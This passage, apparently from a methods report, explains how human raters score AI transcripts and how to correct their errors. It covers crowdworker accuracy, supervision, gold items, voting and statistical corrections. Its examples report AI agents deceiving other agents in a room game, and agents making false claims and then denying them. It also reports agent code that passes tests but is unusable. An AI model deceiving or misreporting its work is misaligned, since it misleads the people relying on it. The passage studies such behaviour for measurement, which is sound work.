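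The researchers recruited 377 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. All had completed more than 5,000 tasks with a success rate of at least 99%. The workers compared pairs of answers and chose the better one or declared a tie. Another 20 raters, whom the paper calls experts, compared a smaller sample of 200 pairs. These 20 had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, which is evidence of good English but not of knowledge about topics such as coffee or stress.

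The researchers turned these choices into Elo ratings, which were developed for chess. An answer gains points by beating others, especially highly rated ones. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one answer will beat the other, counting a tie as half a win.

| Type of answer | Mechanical Turk workers | Raters with a master's degree | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
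| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Several major factual errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 | 710 |

Among the longer answers, the workers' ratings imply that a correct answer would beat one with several major errors only 59% of the time, compared with 83% for the raters with degrees. The workers even rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones, by enough that the long answer would win about 58% of comparisons. An evaluator who used these workers to choose between two chatbots could easily pick the wordier, less accurate one.

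Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain this result, because the researchers had chosen questions that the general public could answer and left out coding and mathematics. Some of the errors were absurd enough to notice without research. The raters with degrees may have read more carefully. They spent about two minutes on each comparison, whereas the interface required workers to wait at least 20 seconds before submitting a choice.

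The results are old, and the raters compared overall quality, so they may have preferred a longer answer for its detail despite its errors. The second group also compared too few pairs for precise ratings. Current systems make less obvious mistakes, which a hurried reader would be even less likely to notice. But the study is still useful evidence that people with long experience and an excellent record in paid rating work don't necessarily check facts.

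For technical work, a program can do some of the checking. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, compared automatic tests with a full review of computer code. METR's *Research Update* describes how an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large software projects. In 38% of attempts, the agent's code passed all the tests that the projects' maintainers had written for the task.

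METR's researchers then reviewed 15 submissions in full and judged that all of them, including the four that had passed every test, needed substantial extra work before the project could accept them. Those four all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in the core function that the maintainers' tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four acceptable.

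This result shows what a score would leave out if a rater could read the test results but not judge the code. An evaluator who checked only whether each submission passed the tests could be right every time and still overstate how much of the work was usable. No non-expert scored the code, so the result doesn't measure raters' accuracy.

The size of the overstatement is uncertain. None of the four submissions that passed was acceptable, but with so few, the true share of acceptable ones could be as high as about half. METR also used mature projects with unusually strict standards, an agent from early 2025, and reviewers who were not the projects' own maintainers. A newer agent may well write better documentation, but its code could still have a fault that its tests don't catch, and someone would need to understand the code to find it.

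### Deception and intent

Raters face several of these difficulties at once when they look for deception. They must notice a claim, compare it with other evidence and decide whether it meets a definition of deception. Sometimes they must also decide what the AI system intended.

In *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), 247 Prolific workers judged 300 transcripts of AI agents talking to each other. The study used their answers to check a model grader that looked for behaviour such as threats and false claims. Of these transcripts, 53 had two raters each, and the pairs agreed on 68% of the yes/no answers, with a kappa of 0.27.

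Without expert scores, these figures can't show how accurate the workers were. If every worker had the same chance of answering each question correctly, and their mistakes were unrelated, 68% agreement would mean 80% accuracy. Their true accuracy is probably lower, because shared misunderstandings and differences in difficulty between questions would both raise agreement.

Judging false claims is demanding because a rater has to look up each suspicious statement in the source documents and remember what the rating guidance counts as false. A wrong date, owner or test result counts if the documents contradict it. So does a reference to an approval or conversation that the documents would have recorded but didn't. Opinions don't count, and neither does leaving out an important fact. An agent's claim that something will happen when the documents say it may doesn't count either, unless the documents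 say the opposite.

The workers had little chance to learn from experience, since they rated fewer than two transcripts each on average. On one question, they applied a narrower definition than the wording required. Their low agreement may therefore reflect unfamiliarity with the rubric as much as a general inability to recognise deception.

Experts also find it hard to spot every invented value in a long chain of reasoning. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of AI agents working together, four experts labelled a sample of transcripts using shared guidelines. They agreed less on this task than on the three other stages they judged, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.398. The paper attributes the low figure to the experts setting different thresholds for calling a value fabricated.

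Agreement can be much higher when the evaluator controls the facts. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which four AI agents choose between four rooms. One room is harmful, and only one agent knows which. A system of three language models and fixed rules put the informed agent's behaviour into one of eight categories, such as naming the dangerous room, proposing it to another agent, or keeping silent about it. Three people also classified the informed agent's behaviour in 24 games. On average, they chose the same category as the system in 85% of games, and a category from the same broad family, such as honest or deceptive behaviour, in 91%.

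The system classified 73% of the agents' games as deceptive, so an annotator who always answered "deceptive" would match it about three times in four in a typical sample. With only 24 games, the margin of error is also wide, and an annotator who matched the system in 22 of them would have a 95% interval from 74% to 98%. The annotators were compared with an automatic system, so their agreement is evidence that people and the system apply the same categories, but not that an expert would apply them too.

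Even so, the annotators had advantages that the Prolific workers lacked. They each classified 24 similar games, so they had time to learn the categories. The game's records showed which room was dangerous and where each agent went, so the annotators didn't have to search documents to find out what had happened. Most importantly, Casey and colleagues defined deception without reference to what the agent believed or intended. An agent that kept silent about the danger and did nothing to help the others counted as deceptive, whatever its reason.

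That definition makes the behaviour much easier to score, but it changes what the rate means. Some readers will think that an agent that says nothing has been selfish but not deceptive. Casey and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is broad, and they report each category separately so that others can calculate a rate under a narrower definition.

Intent is harder to measure, because asking the AI system may not settle it. Smith and colleagues asked each agent afterwards whether it had said anything it believed to be false. Among agents that had made false claims under instructions to deceive, those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged them 18% of the time, and those running on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview always did. The gap could reflect differences in candour or in awareness of what was false. A human rater reading the same transcript has no obvious way to tell which explanation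 is right.

### Which failures a better rubric could fix

Having experts score a sample with the raters' rubric can help identify the problem. If the experts also disagree, the rubric may be vague, or the question may have no agreed answer. If the experts agree with each other but not with the raters, the rubric works for people with the right background, and the raters probably lack knowledge, practice or care. In the empathy study, even the experts disagreed about whether a reply communicated understanding, so the wording of that question was a likely problem. The experts agreed well about practical advice, so rewording that question alone seems less likely to bring the crowdworkers' scores closer to the experts'.

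Rubrics are good at resolving disagreements about degree. In the empathy study, one supporter asked, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" The experts and the trained freelancer agreed that this was an attempt to explore the person's situation. The freelancer rated it strong, but the experts rated it weak because it was superficial and left the person to find help elsewhere. If the freelancer had seen examples of a weak and a strong attempt beside the scale, they might well have given the experts' score. Over many replies, such differences can produce errors like the 30-point one in the freelancers' figure for understanding.

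A rubric can also settle cases that its writers didn't foresee. In some of the code reviews that Smith and colleagues studied, an agent made claims about how the software would run that the available documents neither supported nor contradicted. Their grader didn't count these claims as false. Without that rule, raters would have to guess, and two careful people could easily choose differently. The rule makes the scores consistent, but it leaves out any unsupported claims that were in fact untrue.

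Recognising other mistakes takes understanding that is hard to write down. When a supporter replied "Yea, we all wish things were different", the experts considered it dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone has. Four crowdworkers each interpreted the reply differently, and one thought it validated the person's emotions. A rubric could state that generalising someone's problem counts as dismissing it, which would let a novice recognise this reply, but telling a frightened person that many people feel the same way can also be comforting. Raters have to tell the difference in each new conversation, and even a long list of rules may not cover it.

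Naming a criterion doesn't give raters the facts they need to apply it. Wu and Aji replaced their single overall comparison with separate ones for accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy, the Mechanical Turk workers gave short correct answers a rating of 963 and short answers with several major errors 955, a difference close to what guessing would produce. The researchers had told the workers to judge accuracy but hadn't given them the correct answers. If an evaluator supplies a reliable reference answer, the rater only has to compare two texts, which is much easier.

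A reference answer works for a question with a known solution, but an AI agent may solve a programming task in a way that nobody anticipated. A checklist helps with only some of METR's review criteria. A program can detect formatting errors, and a non-expert can see that documentation is missing. But only someone who understands software can judge whether the agent's own tests cover the important parts of the code, or whether the code will be difficult to maintain.

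In the example with 500 transcripts, a program and a briefly trained rater could together check a claim that "all tests pass". But if the agent says it has fixed the fault the user described, the tests may pass even though the fault remains. The evaluator would then need a programmer to score those transcripts, or would have to limit the measured behaviour to claims that can be checked against the record.

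## What happens when raters work without supervision

Raters who can score transcripts accurately after training may still score them badly when working through several hundred alone. Supervision means that, while the raters work, someone else answers their questions, checks a sample of their scores, sends bad work back, and notices when a rater's standard drifts.

Each of the supervisor's jobs catches a different kind of error. Suppose that in 30 of the 500 agent transcripts, the only false claim is a phrase such as "I've gone through the proofs". Experts count it as a claim to have read everything, but a rater thinks it is too vague to count. The rater misses all 30 false claims, so the measured rate of false claims drops by 6 percentage points, more than the tolerance of 5. The supervisor could prevent this by answering one question. If the rater never asks, a supervisor who rereads 50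 transcripts at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 30. Sending the work back then lets the rater fix the rest, while correcting only the sample would leave most of the error in place. Comparing early and late scores catches raters who applied the rule correctly at first and then grew tired or lenient.

### Decline after an entry test

Band and colleagues selected 15 crowdworkers through entry tests. Five of them had perfect scores on the hour-long test, but in the main task their agreement (kappa) with Claude 2.0, a language model, fell below 0.40. The researchers stopped working with these five and deleted their labels.

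The researchers marked the test against their own labels but the later work against those of Claude, a language model. The result therefore shows only that five people disagreed with Claude, and they may not have become less accurate by an expert's standard. Carelessness is still a likely explanation, because annotators only had to compare a paragraph with a known answer to judge whether an answer was correct, and Band and colleagues had found Claude very accurate at this. Kappa between people and Claude was about 0.74 overall, although deleting the labels of people who disagreed with Claude probably raised that figure.

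The ambiguous texts in the main task could lower anyone's agreement, but the other ten annotators also worked on randomly chosen texts, and their agreement did not fall as far.

Payment may have contributed too. The researchers paid $0.85 per task, which comes to $17 an hour for someone who spends three minutes on each. At the researchers' own pace of 1.3 minutes, it comes to about $39 an hour, so annotators had a reason to hurry once they had passed the test.

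Band and colleagues don't say when the five annotators' work got worse. A second check after the first 20 items would have caught an immediate decline, but only checks throughout the work would have caught a gradual one.

### Daily questions and rejected batches

Ji, Liu and colleagues supervised their raters much more closely in *BeaverTails* (2023). They wanted safety labels for more than 330,000 pairs of questions and AI answers, based on questions people had written to provoke harmful replies. A contractor hired 70 full-time workers from a pool of about 200. Each had at least a college education and had matched the researchers' answers on at least 90% of an entry test.

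The contractor's quality team reviewed every label, collected the workers' questions, and discussed them with the researchers almost daily. The researchers then checked at least 10% of the data from the reviewed batches and accepted a batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they checked. At least two researchers had to inspect a batch before it could be rejected.

Despite the entry test, the researchers rejected every batch in the first two weeks. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Part of the problem was that workers had to judge whether an answer was harmful and rank it against other answers in one step. They disagreed with the researchers about whether a factual error made an answer harmful, and about how an AI assistant should discuss subjects such as gun control. The researchers then split the judgement into 14 yes/no questions about specific harms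 and moved the ranking to a separate stage. Agreement in the quality checks rose by about 15%.

*BeaverTails* is good evidence that checking samples can expose a flawed rubric, but it doesn't show how much the daily questions helped, because no group worked without supervision and the workers gained two months of practice. The final agreement figures are for batches that the contractor's team had already reviewed, so we can infer little from them about how well one worker would score alone. In the full dataset, workers agreed with each other on 81.7% of the safe/unsafe labels.

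Even when a batch passes a 90% agreement rule, the share of answers labelled unsafe can be wrong by 10 percentage points if all the disagreements go in the same direction. A batch with less than 90% agreement can also pass by chance. If the researchers check 100 labels from a batch whose true agreement is 85%, they will accept it about 10% of the time.

### Running an evaluation alone

People who work alone also have nobody to help them with the software. Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VERA* with a dashboard at BNP Paribas, a French bank. The dashboard, which is unrelated to the VERA-MH suicide-risk test, lets staff run standard tests on a language model and read the results without writing code.

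Nine participants tried to launch an evaluation through a guided form, and five succeeded on the first attempt. Two gave up within seconds, one reached the five-minute limit, and one submitted the address of the wrong page. With so few people, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 27% to 81%. Yet participants rated the ease of launching a run on their own at 4.11 out of 5 on average.

Quériaux and colleagues conclude that participants rated the task more favourably than their success justified. The average rating is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems. Nine people returned the questionnaire, probably the same nine who tried the task. If the five who succeeded all gave a 5, the other four must have averaged 3, a reasonable rating from someone who had just failed. The average does show that an evaluator can't use a satisfaction survey to find out whether people completed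 a task.

Nine of the ten people who completed the main part of the study were AI researchers, so people without a technical background might do worse. Launching a run is also very different from scoring behaviour, because it takes a few clicks and doesn't require judging what an AI system did.

Another part of the study is closer to a rater's work. Participants answered factual questions about a finished evaluation without feedback, such as which requirement had the lowest score. They started with the raw files, which contained every answer. Although almost all of them were AI researchers, they got only 27 of 60 answers right and either got the rest wrong or gave up. They then got 42 of 60 right with the dashboard, though practice may explain some of the improvement.

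### Attention and working conditions

One participant in the bank's study abandoned seven of the twelve questions and spent a median of 8.5 seconds per question with the raw files and 3 seconds with the dashboard. The software's timer made this easy to notice. But speed is a poor guide to accuracy among people who are trying. The two participants who read the raw files most accurately took about half as long with the dashboard and got as many answers right. Another participant spent a median of 77.5 seconds per dashboard question and got only two of six right.

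Check questions test attention more directly. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 crowdworkers to label themes in excerpts from community conversations, mostly about COVID-19 and vaccination. Each worker received 20 excerpts with two check questions mixed in. Workers failed 11.6% of the checks in the vaccination task.

That figure probably includes some workers who were paying attention but interpreted the check questions differently. The researchers had chosen questions on which 13 or 14 of 15 earlier workers agreed, so between 7% and 13% of those earlier workers would have failed them too.

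Raters' own accounts suggest why attention might slip. In September 2025, Varsha Bansal reported in the Guardian on the thousands of people who rate Google's AI products through the contractor GlobalLogic (opening reproduced in Casilli, 2025, *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*). Ten raters told the newspaper they worked in silos, according to Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*. SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* quotes a rater from another Guardian article who complained of "vague or incomplete instructions, minimal training, and unrealistic time limits". The SlashGear writer, who had done similar work, also found the time too short.

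Experienced professionals make similar complaints. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications specialist who worked on a contract for a leading AI laboratory said her introduction to the work was isolating and lacked human guidance. The client later sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and workers received no pay for tasks that ran over.

These accounts are testimony, some of it from people in a dispute with their employer. They show that some raters work under time pressure with little help, but not how common this is or how it affects accuracy. They also show that a platform can monitor raters closely without supervising them, by timing every task but having no one answer questions or check the scores.

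### Chatbots and suggested answers

A rater who is short of time may also have a chatbot do the work without telling anyone. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes experiments on detecting and reducing survey respondents' use of language models. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports a survey of researchers about what made them suspect that crowdworkers had used a chatbot and how reliable they found detection tools.

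The questions about suspected chatbot use were for researchers whose participants had written free text. A rater who only clicks "false claim" or "no false claim" leaves no writing to examine, so these signs would often be missing. The temptation to use a chatbot may also differ, because it can save a rater from reading a novel-length transcript. Rates of chatbot use in writing tasks are therefore a poor guide to how many raters use chatbots for scoring.

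Schroeder and colleagues tested the effect of openly showing raters a model's answers. In the control group, five workers labelled each of 200 excerpts without help. Other groups saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted in the form. The researchers kept every label that at least three of the five workers chose.

| Measure | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
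|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that most workers also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's average F1 against the workers' labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The workers followed the suggestions closely whether or not they knew the suggestions came from AI. They also felt more confident and failed check questions about as often as before, so neither their confidence nor the checks revealed the suggestions' influence. The suggestions saved no time, although workers who saw them had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

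The suggestions also changed how common a theme appeared to be. Workers without help marked 4 of the 200 excerpts (2%) as showing a speaker who had based a vaccination decision on data. Workers who saw GPT-4's labels as plain text marked 19 (9.5%). The difference of 7.5 points is larger than the 5-point tolerance in the agent example.

The experiment doesn't show whether the labels became less accurate, because the themes required interpretation and no experts scored the excerpts. GPT-4 may have noticed things that the workers missed. But the suggestions clearly removed the workers' independence. GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79 although its labels had not changed, because the researchers were now comparing them with labels that GPT-4 had influenced. Raters who secretly consult a chatbot similar to a model grader could inflate the grader's apparent accuracy in the same way, which would lead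 an evaluator to trust it more.

Secret use of AI would also defeat a check based on agreement with Claude, like the one Band and colleagues used. A rater who pasted every item into Claude would agree with it almost perfectly and look like the best worker in the group. Catching this requires items that people have scored.

### Hidden gold items

The usual automatic check is to mix in gold items, which are transcripts that experts have already scored. They look like the rest of the work, so raters can't take extra care with them. The evaluator sets a pass mark and removes or retrains raters who fall below it.

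Chance affects the result more than one might expect. Suppose there are 20 gold items and the pass mark is 18. If a rater scores each item correctly with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of passing is

190p¹⁸(1 − p)² + 20p¹⁹(1 − p) + p²⁰.

The three terms are the chances of getting exactly 18, 19 and 20 items right. For a rater who is right 80% of the time, these chances are 13.7%, 5.8% and 1.2%, so this rater passes about 21% of the time. A rater who is right 95% of the time fails about 8% of the time. The table compares this test with a shorter and a longer one.

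| Rater's true accuracy | Passes with 2 of 2 right | Passes with at least 18 of 20 | Passes with at least 90 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 49% | 4% | Under 0.1% |
| 80% | 64% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 81% | 68% | 58% |
| 95% | 90% | 92% | 99% |

Schroeder and colleagues gave each worker two checks, which do little to separate good raters from mediocre ones. A hundred checks separate them well, but experts need a lot of time to score 100 long transcripts. The same gold items can be used for every rater, and the evaluator can also use them to correct the final total. However, raters may recognise items they have seen before or share the answers, so the evaluator needs to replace the items from time to time.

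The mix of gold items matters as much as their number. If only two of the 20 contain a false claim, a rater who marks every transcript "no false claim" gets 18 right and passes. With ten of each kind, the same rater gets ten right. The evaluator can also set a separate pass mark for each kind. If the mark is nine out of ten, a rater who catches only half of false claims has about a 1% chance of reaching it on the items that contain one.

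Detecting drift takes more gold items than detecting a bad rater. Suppose a rater is right 95% of the time on the first 250 transcripts and 80% on the last 250. With ten gold items in each half, the rater would average 9.5 right in the first half and 8 in the second. But a rater who stays at 95% would get 8 or fewer right in the second half about 9% of the time.

Testing more often also removes more good raters. If an evaluator repeats the 20-item test every week and removes anyone who fails, four weeks of testing will remove about 27% of the raters who are right 95% of the time. Adding up each rater's results over several weeks is fairer, but it takes longer to reveal a sudden decline.

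Finally, gold items only test the kinds of judgement they contain. Evaluators often choose clear cases so that nobody can dispute the answer, as Band and colleagues did for their entry test. Clear cases catch raters who aren't reading, but not careful raters who misunderstand a vague claim such as "I've gone through the proofs". Gold items can catch that mistake only if they include vague claims that the experts have agreed how to score.

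### What software can replace

Software can do much of the routine checking. It can insert gold items, record how long raters take and compare their early scores with their late ones. It can also require raters to copy the sentence containing any false claim they report, and it can check that the sentence appears in the transcript. Requiring a quotation makes it harder for raters to invent a reason for a score, but it doesn't catch false claims they overlook.

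Answering questions is harder to automate. The form can have a "can't decide" button that sends difficult transcripts to an expert, so the expert doesn't have to be present while raters work. But someone still has to answer, and to share the answer with every rater who may face the same problem. A chatbot could answer immediately, but the experiment with GPT-4's labels suggests that many raters would follow its advice even when the experts would disagree with it.

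Software also can't determine whether the rater or the rubric caused a low score. In the first two weeks of *BeaverTails*, a program that applied the 90% rule would have rejected the same batches as the researchers did. If it had then replaced the workers, the new ones would probably have failed too, because the task would have been just as confusing. Instead, the contractor asked for urgent meetings with the researchers, who then realized that their criteria for harm were too simple.

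## Combining raters and correcting their scores

After training the raters, an evaluator can further reduce the error in a measured rate. The evaluator can have several people score each transcript, so that one person's slip doesn't decide the result. The evaluator can also estimate how often the raters are wrong and correct the rate accordingly. Either approach can fail badly if raters make the same mistakes or if their error rates change.

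### Majority voting

Suppose three people score each transcript, and the evaluator keeps the answer that at least two of them gave. Each person has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and their mistakes are independent. When a transcript contains a false claim, all three find it with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two find it with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority therefore has a sensitivity of 0.896. The same calculation for specificity gives 0.972.

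If 5% of transcripts contain a false claim, the rate measured by majority vote is 0.896 × 5% + 0.028 × 95%, or about 7.1%. It would be 13.5% with a single rater and about 5.5% with five.

Voting helps only if each rater is right more often than wrong. If an agent words its false claims so confidently that each rater catches 40% of them, a majority of three catches only 35%. Flagging a transcript whenever any of the three objects would catch 78% of these claims, but it would also flag 27% of clean transcripts if each rater has a specificity of 0.9.

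The gain also depends on raters making different mistakes. If all three are wrong about the same transcripts, the majority's measured rate is 13.5%, the same as one rater's. If half of each rater's mistakes are shared by all three and the other half are unrelated, the majority's measured rate is about 9.8%, and adding raters with the same shared mistakes could not bring it below 9.25%. Real raters do share mistakes, or at least interpretations, judging by the votes in the study by Zhao and colleagues.

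### Weighting raters by their error rates

A majority vote counts a careful rater and a careless one equally. The Dawid-Skene method, published in 1979, gives more weight to raters who appear more accurate, and it needs no expert scores. It starts from provisional answers, such as the majority's, and estimates each rater's sensitivity and specificity against them. It then uses those estimates to calculate the probability that each transcript shows the behaviour. These probabilities serve as better provisional answers, and the method repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

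For example, suppose 20% of transcripts contain a false claim. Rater A has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.98, while B and C each have a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.8. A flags a transcript and the other two don't. The odds of a false claim start at 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. A's flag multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.02 = 45, and each of the other answers multiplies them by 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. The final odds are about 1.58, a probability of 61%, so the method scores the transcript as containing a false claim even though most of the raters didn't flag it.

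Agreement between raters can be enough to estimate their error rates. Three raters answering a yes/no question can produce eight patterns of answers, and the frequencies of seven determine the eighth. There are also seven unknowns: three sensitivities, three specificities and the true rate. Three raters are therefore just enough, provided they do better than guessing, but two give too few patterns.

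The calculation assumes that, among items with the same true answer, one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose B and C left the same training session believing that an agent's claim that "all tests pass" needs no checking, while A checks it against the agent's record. Because B and C agree, the method will tend to estimate that they are accurate and that A raises false alarms. With only three raters, the evaluator can't test the assumption, because estimating the unknowns uses up all the data. A fourth rater makes a test possible, and including some gold items ties the estimates to answers that don't depend on the raters.

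The method also needs enough scores from each person to estimate their error rates. The Prolific workers who looked for deception in agents' messages rated fewer than two transcripts each on average, which is far too few.

### More transcripts or more raters

Scoring each transcript three times costs about three times as much as scoring it once, so the evaluator must decide whether to spend the money on more transcripts instead. The table compares two ways of using 1,500 scores when the true rate is 5% and the raters' mistakes are unrelated.

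| Design | Expected measured rate | Systematic error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 transcripts, one rater each | 13.5% | +8.5 points | 0.9 points |
| 500 transcripts, majority of three | 7.1% | +2.1 points | 1.2 points |

Reading more transcripts reduces random error, while adding raters reduces the systematic error from individual slips. Adding raters is much better here if the evaluator reports the uncorrected rate. If the evaluator can correct the systematic error in another way, reading more transcripts has an advantage.

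Random error matters most when researchers want to know whether repeating a study would produce the same ranking. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared rating a set of documents once with rating half as many documents twice. Rating more documents once consistently gave more stable rankings. But a stable ranking can still be wrong, because raters who prefer long answers, for instance, will prefer them again when the study is repeated.

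Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied the same choice for tasks on which people legitimately disagree. In *Forest vs Tree*, they simulated ratings based on real datasets about subjects such as toxic comments and unsafe chatbot conversations. One simulated model answered with the same spread of opinions as people, and another gave partly random answers. They varied the number of items and raters to find how many ratings it took to show that the first model was better. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than 10 raters per item.

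Korn and Welty (2026) summarise this work in *Building better AI benchmarks*. They recommend more items to check whether a model matches the majority's answer, and more raters to capture the range of opinion. Suppose six in ten people would call one comment toxic and nine in ten would call another toxic. Both comments have the same majority answer, and a few ratings will usually find it. Telling the two comments apart takes many more ratings, since even with ten raters, the estimate of a 60% share has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

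A later study, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), only partly supports this rule. It resampled real ratings instead of simulating them. The table shows the smallest tested budget that separated the two models and the best number of raters per item at that budget. These results come from the version of the analysis that doesn't account for each rater's habits.

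| Ratings of | Matching the majority's answer | Matching the spread of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 500 ratings, 1 rater per item | 500 ratings, 9 per item |
| Chatbot conversations | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item | 1,000 ratings, 40 per item |
| Offensive texts, 21 countries | 10,000 ratings, 100 per item | 1,000 ratings, 100 per item |

For toxic comments, one rater per item was best for matching the majority, as Korn and Welty's rule predicts. On the other two datasets, even matching the majority took many raters per item. The number of ratings needed also depends on how different the two models are. The figures above are for a worse model with 30% of its answers randomly altered. With 20% altered, matching the majority on the chatbot conversations took 25,000 ratings instead of 5,000. An evaluator therefore shouldn't treat 1,000 ratings as enough to estimate how often an agent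 makes false claims, which is a different problem from telling two models apart.

The same study then accounted for raters' habits. A strict rater is strict on every item, so 20 scores from one person contain less information than one score from each of 20 people. The toxic comments came in batches of 20, and the same raters scored every comment in a batch. When the resampling kept those batches together, the budget for matching the majority rose from 500 ratings to 2,500, and the budget for matching the spread doubled to 1,000.

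Raters' habits also affect measured rates. Suppose five people each score a fifth of the transcripts, and false-positive rates vary between people with a standard deviation of 5 points. The group's average false-positive rate then has a standard error of 5 / √5, or 2.2 points, however many transcripts each person reads. With 20 people it would be 1.1 points. The Stanford AIMS Lab notes in its textbook that adding items does nothing if the problem is disagreement between raters. But a larger group costs more to train, and each member has less time to learn the rubric.

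### Correcting the rate with known error rates

If the evaluator knows the raters' sensitivity and specificity, there is no need to fix individual scores. The formula for the measured rate p can be rearranged to give the true rate. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate t gives

p = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × t + (1 − specificity),

and solving for t gives

t = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

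Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. For the rater who reported 13.5%, it gives (0.135 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.035 / 0.7 = 5%.

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate both error rates from a calibration set that both experts and raters have scored. Suppose the set contains 100 clean transcripts and the raters mark 90 of them correctly. The estimated specificity is 0.9, with a standard error of 0.03. The corrected rate should have been 0.7% if the true specificity is 0.87, or 8.9% if it is 0.93. If the specificity is two standard errors below the estimate, the formula gives a negative rate, which is impossible.

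A small error in the expected false-alarm rate changes the corrected rate substantially here, because most of the flagged transcripts are false alarms. The evaluator subtracts 10 points for expected false alarms from 13.5, which leaves only 3.5, and dividing by 0.7 then enlarges any error in the number subtracted. An error in sensitivity matters much less. If sensitivity is 0.76 or 0.84 instead of 0.8, the corrected rate is 5.3% or 4.7%.

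For a rare behaviour, most of the calibration set should therefore be clean transcripts. For this rater, an approximate rule derived by Lee and colleagues gives about 4.5 clean transcripts for each one with a false claim. With 1,000 other transcripts to score and 200 for calibration, using this ratio instead of an even split lowers the standard error of the corrected rate from 4.4 points to 3.6. The evaluator has to choose the calibration transcripts without looking at the raters' scores. If experts checked mainly the transcripts that raters had flagged, the calibration set would contain too many of the false claims that raters catch, and the estimated sensitivity would be too high.

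Recent papers develop the correction for model graders. The same algebra applies to people, but their error rates vary more. A group's average error rates apply only if the same people, in about the same proportions, score both the calibration set and the remaining transcripts. If raters score the calibration set while fresh and the rest while tired, the correction will use the wrong error rates.

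### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach uses the expert scores to estimate the raters' overall bias, without separating misses from false alarms. Prediction-powered inference treats the raters' scores as predictions of what experts would say. In its basic form,

estimated rate = raters' rate on the large set − (raters' rate − experts' rate on the calibration set).

Suppose raters flag false claims in 13.5% of 1,000 transcripts. In a random calibration set of another 200, they flag 28 (14%), and experts find false claims in 12 (6%). The raters' figure is 8 points too high on the calibration set, so the corrected estimate for the 1,000 transcripts is 13.5 − 8, or 5.5%.

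This version can be less precise than the experts' own rate, because it adds the raters' noise to the result. A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the raters' scores count:

estimated rate = experts' rate + λ × (raters' rate on the large set − raters' rate on the calibration set).

The estimate uses only the expert scores when λ is 0 and is the same as the basic version when λ is 1. The evaluator picks the λ that gives the smallest expected error. This λ is close to 0 when the raters' scores carry little information.

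*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the precision of each method. The table shows the results of applying them to the rater with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, with 200 randomly chosen expert-scored transcripts and 1,000 others.

| Method | Standard error at a true rate of 5% | At 20% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
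| Expert scores alone | 1.5 points | 2.8 points | 3.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| PPI++ | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.7 |

At a true rate of 5%, the evaluator would get a better estimate by ignoring the 1,000 non-expert scores than by correcting them with the Rogan-Gladen formula. Even with PPI++, the scores barely improve the estimate. They are more useful at true rates of 20% and 50%, where false alarms don't far outnumber real cases.

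Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on people's choices between answers from pairs of AI models. Two model graders predicted which answer people had preferred, and the researchers used a tenth of the human choices, fewer than 50 per pair, for calibration. The 90% intervals for one model's win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with the Rogan-Gladen correction and 27 to 30 with PPI++. An ordinary interval from the calibration choices alone would have been about 25 points wide. With graders this weak and a calibration set this small, the 400 or so extra predictions per pair seem to have added little.

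The Rogan-Gladen correction has the important advantage that it can remain valid when the true rate changes, as long as the raters' sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose the evaluator calibrated the raters on an agent that made false claims in 20% of transcripts, and the raters flagged 24%. After an update, the agent's true rate is 5% and the raters flag 13.5%. Basic prediction-powered inference would subtract the old bias of 4 points and give 9.5%, while the Rogan-Gladen formula would give 5%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations that varied the true rate in the calibration set.

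PPI++ is the better choice when experts can score a random sample of the transcripts the evaluator wants to measure. It also works for numerical scores, which the Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't cover. The Rogan-Gladen correction suits an evaluator who must reuse an old calibration set, has measured specificity very precisely, and has good reason to think the error rates haven't changed.

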